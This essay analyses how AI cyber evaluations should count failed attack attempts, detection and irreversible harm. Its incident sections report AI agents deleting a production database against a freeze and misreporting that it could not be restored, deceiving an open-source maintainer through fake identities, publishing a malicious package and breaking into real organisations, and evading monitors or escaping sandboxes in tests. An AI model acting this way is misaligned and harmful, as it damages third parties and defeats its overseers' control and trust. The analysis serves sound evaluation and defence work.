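An estimate that counts only successes misses a larger share of the harm from weak models than from strong ones, and weak models also look safest. In Palisade's replication tests, Qwen3.5-122B left about eight compromised machines for every working copy it made. The owner of a compromised machine has to clean it whether or not a copy ever runs there, so a failure of this kind might do nearly as much harm to its victim as a success.

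Some defences lower the chance of success but increase the total harm. Suppose an actor will make up to fifty attempts, stopping if one succeeds, and each failure does a twentieth as much harm as a success. A new defence cuts s, the chance that each attempt succeeds, from 5% to 1%, but doesn't stop the actor from trying again. The overall chance of success falls from 92% to 39%, while the expected number of failures rises from about 18 to 39. If a success does one unit of harm, the expected total rises from 1.8 units to 2.35. The defence would still be worthwhile if it also stopped attempts before they could do much damage.

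Rare disasters can account for most of the average harm per failure. If one failure in a hundred does ten times as much harm as a success and the other 99 do none, the expected harm from 19 failures is 1.9 times the harm from one success. A tester who watched 19 such failures would still have an 83% chance of seeing no harm.

The formula also holds only if harms add up. Ten outages at a hospital may be ten times as bad as one, but stealing the same customer list ten times is not ten times as bad as stealing it once. So failures spread across many victims are likely to do more total harm than the same number against a single victim.

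### When is a change irreversible?

A change is irreversible if every way of restoring the important features of the earlier state would cost more than the victim can spend or take longer than it can wait. An evaluator has to decide which features are important and what those two limits are. A shop that can wait a day for its database may recover fully from a deletion that would be irreversible for a hospital in the middle of an operation.

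Some changes are physically impossible to reverse, however much money or time is available. Nobody can bring back a patient who died during an outage, or erased data that had no other copy. Disclosure is also irreversible. A company can delete every copy of a stolen chat history that it finds, but it cannot make readers forget the contents or be sure that no other copy exists.

Other changes are too expensive for some victims to reverse. After the July attack, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. A company with less money might have had to close or keep using machines it no longer trusted.

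A victim can also discover a reversible change too late to undo it. Suppose a company keeps each backup for 30 days and an intruder quietly corrupts its records. If the company has the same chance of noticing every day, with a median of 14 days as in Mandiant's investigations, there is a 23% chance that it will lose its last good backup before it notices the corruption. At the 122-day median for espionage, the chance is 84%. Slow detection therefore increases the harm of each failure as well as giving the actor more attempts.

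### Two attempts at a formal measure

Researchers have tried to define side effects mathematically so that they can train agents to avoid them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the states an agent can still reach with the states it could have reached by doing nothing. The penalty is

average over all states x of max(R(baseline, x) − R(current, x), 0)

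where R(y, x) measures how easily the agent can get from state y to state x, and the baseline is the state that would have followed from inaction. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it cannot.

For example, a database might be online, offline or deleted. An agent can reach all three states while the database is online or offline, but it can't reach the other two once the database is deleted without a backup. If the database would otherwise have stayed online, taking it offline brings no penalty, while deleting it brings a penalty of 2/3 because two of the three states are now out of reach. If there is a backup, deletion brings no penalty. A discounted version of R gives less credit for states that take longer to reach, so it still applies part of the penalty when recovery is slow.

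The states are hard to choose and weight. A real computer network has far too many to list, and a simple average gives the same weight to the loss of a temporary file as to the loss of a medical record. The description of the states can also leave out the harm. If an agent copies the database and publishes it, the database is still online, so the penalty is zero unless the description includes who has seen the data.

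Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and measure how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do on goal i from then on. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to keep a database answering queries and to control as many machines as possible. Deleting the database might lower the first score from 10 to 0, a penalty of 10. Stealing an administrator's password might raise the second score from 2 to 8, a penalty of 6. Relative reachability would ignore the stolen password because it counts only lost options, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises gains in power. In small simulated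 worlds, Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents more cautious.

The measure tracks the agent's own abilities, which may have little to do with how its actions affect people. An agent that publishes a stranger's records can still do everything it could do before, so it may receive no penalty. It might also build a second agent to do the damage while its own scores stay the same, which is a problem because one of the threats is an AI that copies itself.

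Both measures were meant for training, and neither gives a value for harm per failure that an evaluator could put into the formula. The best evidence so far for that value is what agents have damaged in practice and how much of it their victims could restore.

### A deleted database that came back

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using Replit's AI coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated his instructions in eleven all-caps warnings. The agent ran the destructive commands after its queries returned no results.

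This was a failed programming task, not an attack, and it mainly harmed the agent's own user. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. NDTV (2025) reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones.

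The deletion was reversible because a backup existed. Replit's documentation page *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include connected databases. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted Masad's statement that users could restore a project with one click, and criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim that they could not.

SaaStr says the false claim nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it until the backup expired, a reversible deletion would have become permanent. The harm was small because Replit had backups and Lemkin persisted, so the case is weak evidence of what the same deletion would do to a company without backups. The false claim also shows why an evaluator should not rely on an agent's account of whether its damage is permanent.

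### Malicious code that a maintainer refused

In AISI's cyber test of July 2026, agents acted against real people in 10 of 122 runs. The test shows how much the outcome of a failed attempt can depend on the people the agent encounters. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35 runs. Other models took none in their 44 runs.

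In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of its task. The agent invented identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report showing that, after someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent used a second account to post a supposedly independent review in favour of the code.

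AISI says that the attempts failed and that its investigation found no real-world harm from them, although some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent then briefly accessed. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

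The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. The disagreement with AISI is mostly about what counts as harm. No malicious code entered the project, but volunteers spent time dealing with a deceptive stranger and may now trust newcomers less. Deleting the fake account would not give them that time back. One such episode is a minor harm, but thousands could make open-source work much harder.

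The absence of serious harm is also weak evidence about how often such actions cause it. Even if the 19 actions had been independent, seeing no serious harm would be compatible with a harm rate of up to about 15%. They were not independent, since most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the true rate could be higher. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

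A mistake in the test's instructions was part of the cause. In some runs, it led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. But AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so correcting the instructions would probably have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

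In one incident, Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. It learned that the company's staff installed a software package that did not yet exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. The code stole login details from one of them, which belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

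The attempt never reached the fictional company, and the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. Pass@k would count the run as a failure, even though it led to a real break-in. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. The harm could have been much worse if ordinary companies had installed the package, but its name was new, so few ordinary users had any reason to look for it.

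Three other Claude models did damage after their attempts had stalled. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions failing to get the flag from its assigned target. It then found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded its users' email addresses and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

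In the fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to end the task, but the command did not work because of another misconfiguration. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times, broke into a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information.

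The harm in these three cases came late in long attempts that were already failing. A limit of 700 actions would have ended the Opus 4.7 and research-model runs before either broke into an outside organisation. It would also have stopped Mythos 5 before it published its package, but not before it looked for money online. Such a limit also lowers s, because it ends attempts that would have succeeded later.

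Letting an agent give up may reduce the harm from a failed attempt. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This result is encouraging for preventing accidental harm, but it would not apply to an attacker who wants the agent to continue.

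In Anthropic's simulated version of the scenario, the agent could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are among the few published figures on how often a stuck agent resorts to seriously harmful actions. They probably overstate the rate for ordinary failures, since most tasks have a legitimate solution.

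The victims could repair some of the damage. They could change stolen passwords, and the company that Opus 4.7 attacked could recreate the deleted account. In July 2026 Anthropic said it was working to put things right with the two organisations it had reached, and it later said it had notified everyone affected. Irregular, which ran the tests with Anthropic, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the underlying issue was resolved before the first disclosure and that nothing remains active. That prevents further break-ins but does not undo the copying of chat histories and private information. It helps that the copies were made for a company that wants to repair the damage, since a criminal would have kept or sold them.

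The delay probably also ruled out some remedies. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. If a criminal had obtained the same passwords, those victims would have lost months in which they could have changed them.

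### Could a failed attack start a conflict?

A failed attack can also do harm through the victim's response. Suppose a criminal's agent tries to steal payroll data from a defence ministry, fails, and leaves its tools on the network. The ministry can tell that someone broke in but may not know why, and similar tools could be used to prepare for sabotage. If the traffic came through hacked machines in a rival country, the ministry might blame that country's government and retaliate. This scenario is hypothetical, and the public accounts of the incidents described here do not report any state retaliating against another.

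If the argument is right, a failed attempt may carry more of this risk than a successful one, because a clumsy failure leaves evidence that the ministry could misread, while a thief who copies the payroll data unnoticed leaves it nothing to misread. A failure could then do more harm than a success, and detection would bring a danger as well as benefits.

AI agents could make misattribution more likely because even their operators may not know what they have done. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents had broken in. Governments can sometimes calm a dispute by asking each other directly whether they were responsible, but a government in OpenAI's position could sincerely deny an attack that its own systems had carried out. A rival that later found proof would have good reason to think the government had lied.

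There are also good reasons to expect restraint from governments, which deal with failed intrusions all the time and have little cause to use force over one that damaged nothing. They can usually take weeks to investigate, and an operator that discovers its mistake in that time can admit it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The risk of conflict is greatest when leaders already expect an attack and think they have only hours to respond. Nobody has the data to estimate how likely a failed attempt is to cause a conflict under those conditions, so any figure for this part of the harm per failure would be a guess.

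## Should evaluations subtract the cost of failure from success rates?

When an attempt fails, the attacker can lose its chance to try again, and other people can lose data, time or safety. Only the attacker's losses should lower the success rate. If an evaluator also subtracted harm to others, the most destructive models would look the safest. The main open question is whether a published score should already account for the chance that someone detects and stops the attacker, or whether readers should make that adjustment themselves.

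### The argument for a discount

If defenders notice failures and respond before the attacker has used up its attempts, pass@k overstates the attacker's chance of success, because it is calculated as if the attacker can make all k attempts unhindered.

The overstatement also grows with k. With s = 5% and c = 10%, pass@k is 1.5 times the discounted figure at ten attempts and 2.7 times at fifty. But extra attempts sometimes raise a score only a little. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts, while the simple formula gives 96% for four.

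The argument also assumes that important decisions rest on these figures, and the evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company added safeguards because Mythos 5.1 did well on cyber tests, although the model was still in the lower of the company's two risk tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines automated tests with work supervised by experts. In one supervised test, Astra looked for unknown flaws in a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

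Lowering success rates to account for detection would probably not have changed either company's decision. Astra could fail any number of times in the browser test, and so could a real attacker with a private copy of the browser. In one of Anthropic's tests, which starts from known crashes in Firefox, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts (98%). Even if a single failure had ended the campaign, the chance of success would still have been 98%. The adjustment matters much more for attacks on live networks by models that usually fail.

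### What developers count today

The 2026 system cards use several ways of counting attempts, sometimes for the same test.

| Test | Attempts | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | Five per flaw | Full credit if any attempt achieves the final goal; Astra scored 100% |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | Four per task | Pass@1 and pass@4 |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | Five per flaw in each of two settings | Average progress per attempt, progress across three randomly chosen attempts, and 222 complete attacks in 410 attempts |
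| Anthropic, Firefox | Five per type of crash | 245 complete attacks in 250 attempts |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI gives credit for progress across five attempts and Anthropic for progress across three, so their headline percentages are not directly comparable. In one of Anthropic's two settings, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early, which raised the model's average progress from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16 steps.

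An evaluation can run many attempts without inflating its score. *Cybench*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results on the benchmark of the same name, lists 10 or 30 attempts per challenge but reports pass@1. The extra attempts make the estimate of s more precise without raising it.

The choice of metric also affects how much a new model seems to have improved. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six out of ten at least once and Astra solved nine, a 50% increase, while the average success rate more than doubled. For an attacker who gets only one or two attempts, the average measures the improvement better.

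None of the tests in the table has a defender who watches for failures and stops the model. Both companies test detection, but they report the results separately from their cyber scores. OpenAI secretly instructed Astra to escape from a sandbox and disable a monitoring process while working on ordinary coding tasks. Astra sometimes evaded a monitor that had access only to its reasoning, but never one that also had access to its actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. These results are more relevant to self-exfiltration than to attacks on other companies, because the monitors run inside the developer's systems.

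According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google DeepMind's cyber tests include eight challenges covering four skills, one of which is operational security, the ability to act without being detected.

The companies' safety frameworks do not settle whether to apply a discount. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either develop attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. The definition does not specify how many attempts the model may make or whether a defender may respond. In OpenAI's tests, hardening mostly means protections built into the software, which lower s. A security team watching the target would raise c. A discount could matter for carrying out an attack, but hardly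 at all for developing one in private.

To reach Anthropic's higher tier, a model must conduct cyber operations on its own, with new offensive methods and "adaptive persistence". Persistence could include recovering after a defender responds, but Anthropic sets no success rate or number of attempts. Google DeepMind's framework tracks a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

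### Detection depends on the target

The main objection to a discount is that c depends on the defender, so it is not a property of the model. In AISI's cloud exercise, one security product missed everything the agents did, while another flagged some of it. A score that included c would partly measure the defender the evaluator assumed, and evaluators who assumed different defenders would publish different scores for the same model.

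But s depends on the target too. Anthropic's Firefox test omits the browser's own sandbox and some other protections, so the 98% applies only to that setup. Visibility also depends partly on the model, since the StealthBench judges faulted 15% of one model's successes and 45% of another's. The objection is a good reason not to publish a discounted score alone, because readers could not remove the evaluator's assumption about c, but evaluators can still publish s alongside results for several values of c.

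A rough value of c can still be useful. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as highly uncertain, but uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritize. Rough estimates of detection could be used in the same way. With s = 5%, the ceiling on eventual success is 40% if c is 8% and 30% if c is 12%. Assuming that c is zero makes a much larger difference, because it removes the ceiling.

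Another objection is that attackers can choose weak targets. Suppose one organisation in ten ignores its alerts (c = 0) and the rest have c = 50%. With s = 5% and up to fifty attempts per target, an attacker that picks targets at random succeeds against 18% of them. An evaluator who used the average c of 45% would predict only 10%. If the attacker can tell which organisations ignore alerts, it can target those and succeed 92% of the time.

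This is a strong reason to keep the undiscounted figure for criminals with long lists of targets, but a poor reason to use it for a threshold about hardened targets. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, takes a similar approach in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact. Companies could add how many failed attempts the target would tolerate.

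### Early warnings

A capability test should ideally give a warning before defences are ready, which is a reason to prefer a score that errs high. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model almost four weeks later, after strengthening its safeguards. It might have lost some of that time if it had waited for someone to measure c. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds to give early warning, and ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber threshold.

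A company can get the same early warning by setting a lower threshold, and everyone can then see how large the safety margin is. The margin from ignoring detection shrinks as models improve. With c = 10% and 16 attempts, pass@k is 1.9 times the discounted figure when s = 1%, but only 1.2 times when s = 30%. At s = 30%, pass@16 is already above 99%, so it can barely rise if the next model is better. OpenAI's ExploitBench score has reached this point, with Astra getting 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested.

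Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Anthropic says that the wide safety margin on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, which could include work by people defending their own systems. Still, a company may not know in advance how low to set its threshold, especially if abilities jump from one model to the next. Until it does, it is sensible to publish the undiscounted score as an upper bound.

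### Counting a safeguard twice

Developers usually assess a model's abilities first and its safeguards afterwards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates inherent risk from the residual risk left after mitigation. Anthropic ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, then tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1, which has the same weights. OpenAI counts monitoring and account bans among its safeguards, and says repeated attempts to chain exploits can lead it to act against an account.

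If the capability score already includes a discount for detection, the safeguards team may apply it again. Suppose an attacker with s = 5% plans fifty attempts. The AI provider's monitoring gives c = 10%, which lowers the chance of at least one success from 92% to 34%, a cut of 63%. If the safeguards team starts from 34% and takes off another 63%, it gets 13%, less than half the actual risk.

Evaluators should state whose detection each assessment covers. An attack on an outside company can alert both the company's security team and the AI provider. If each independently stops the campaign after 10% of failures, the combined c is 19% and the chance of success is 22%. Evaluators should count both defenders, but they have to combine the two values of c before using the formula. Applying the 63% reduction once for each defender would again give 13%, which is too low.

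Defences are easiest to count twice in self-exfiltration, because the developer is both the target and the AI provider. The developer's monitoring should therefore appear only in the safeguards assessment. For a cyberattack, the victim's defences can go into the threat scenario and the provider's into the safeguards assessment.

At present, developers may be more likely to leave detection out than to count it twice. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an automated attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. Anthropic's automated attacker can make 400 calls to the model on tasks that include self-replication. If the safeguards block the attacker, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. In both tests, a blocked attempt uses up only some of the attacker's allotted attempts or calls, while a real user might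 lose their account.

### One model, four scores

Suppose a model has s = 20% and c = 25% and may make up to ten attempts. Defenders notice successes as often as failures and act at once, but they cannot undo a success. The table shows how this invented model would score under four reporting practices.

| Reporting practice | Score | Threat model it suits | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted pass@10 | 89% | Many weak targets, or rehearsal on a private copy | Overstates success against a guarded target |
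| Single-attempt rate | 20% | A target that allows only one attempt | Understates the danger from an attacker who can retry |
| Success without exposure, per attempt | 15% | Spying, or covert action inside a developer's systems | Counts a noisy theft as a failure even if the thief keeps the data |
| Range in which an alert about a failure ends the campaign | 50% | Repeated attempts on one guarded network, or self-exfiltration | Depends on that range's defenders and assumes they respond at once |

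The highest score is about six times the lowest, although all four describe the same model. None of the scores alone shows whether a population of autonomously replicating copies would grow, because growth depends on s and c separately. With these values, each copy produces 0.2 new copies per attempt on average, and failures remove 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so the population would have no tendency to grow.

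A single-attempt success rate is most informative when it is high. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On tasks of that length, the model has at least an 80% chance of eventual success, even if its first failure ends the campaign. Uncertainty about c therefore matters little for such tasks, although a defended target might lower s.

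The rate of success without exposure resembles the safe success rate in StealthBench. It applies to one attempt, so it can understate the chances of a spy who keeps trying until someone notices. In this example, such a spy has a 37% chance of succeeding unseen within ten attempts. Dawson and Wood released StealthBench partly to help people develop stealthier agents for security testing, so a high score is good for an authorised tester but a warning for someone assessing a dangerous model. Because the judges also fault destructive actions, a model can get a lower score by doing more damage.

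A range that ends the campaign at the first alert comes closest to the discounted formula, but real defenders may respond more slowly. If they responded five attempts late, the chance of eventual success would rise from 50% to 84%. Testers who end every campaign at the first alert also can't see what would have happened with a slower response. They could instead let most campaigns continue and record when each alert occurred, then stop some campaigns at the first alert to see whether agents behave differently when alerts have consequences.

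### The cost of active defenders

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND recommend testing models against defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They think simpler tests may soon stop distinguishing between models, but they warn that tests with active defenders are "significantly more complex and expensive to construct" and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

They do not estimate the cost of such a test, but by a rough calculation, skilled labour would probably cost far more than the model. To estimate c to within about ten percentage points, testers need roughly 70 to 100 failures. At s = 20%, that means about 90 to 125 attempts, compared with the ten that AISI made on each of its ranges. At the $40 per attempt that Irregular reported for one challenge, 125 attempts would cost about $5,000 in computing. If each attempt lasted four hours, every member of the defending team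 would also spend 500 hours on the test.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports a call for tests in environments that resemble real production systems, but also warns that models are getting better at trying to break out of isolated ones. More realistic test environments therefore need stronger barriers, which make evaluations more expensive, because a failed test could otherwise harm outsiders.

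AI defenders would make the tests cheaper and easier to repeat, since every model could face the same opponent. But a model that beats an AI defender may not beat a human team, and the defender will become outdated. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders as well as attackers, so a value of c measured this year could be too low next year. A sensible compromise would be to use a fixed AI defender in every test and a human team in a small sample, to check how much their results differ.

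### What evaluators could publish instead

Evaluators could publish enough data for readers to apply their own discount for failure, instead of choosing one for everyone. The list below is an inference from the formulas and incidents, not an existing standard.

| Data | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| The outcome of every attempt, listed by task | Estimate s for each target and recalculate pass@k for any k |
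| Alerts in each attempt, with the monitoring product and its settings | Estimate how often a similar defender would notice a failure |
| Time from the first noticeable action to the alert, and the length of the attempt | Judge whether a response would come in time |
| Accounts, passwords and other assets lost in each attempt | Work out how many attempts the attacker can afford |
| Changes left behind, and whether testers could reverse them | Estimate the harm per failure and any help to the next attempt |

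Results for each task matter because an average can hide large differences between tasks. Anthropic's 410 attempts produced 222 complete attacks, an average success rate of 54%. If every flaw were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 98%. If the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, that chance would stay at 54%.

Suppose an evaluator publishes the results of 100 attempts on one target, with 20 successes and 80 failures, and monitoring software raised an alert in 40 of the failures. If a company acts in time on half of such alerts, then c, the chance that a failure ends the attack campaign, is 25%, and an attacker with ten attempts has a 50% chance of success. If the company acts in time on every alert, c is 50% and the attacker's chance falls to 33%. If nobody reads the alerts, the same published results give the attacker an 89%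 chance.

Small tests would leave c very uncertain. If four out of eight failures raised an alert, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 84%. With 40 out of 80, the range narrows to 39% to 61%. Very capable models produce few failures to learn from, but c matters less when failures are rare, as in the Firefox test.

Some of these details could help attackers. Evaluators can avoid most of that risk by publishing counts, times and the general type of each change, but not which actions the monitoring missed. The monitoring product's name and settings are more sensitive, because an attacker could combine them with the alert rate to look for poorly protected companies. Evaluators could share those details only with defenders and other testers, and publish a broad description of the monitoring.
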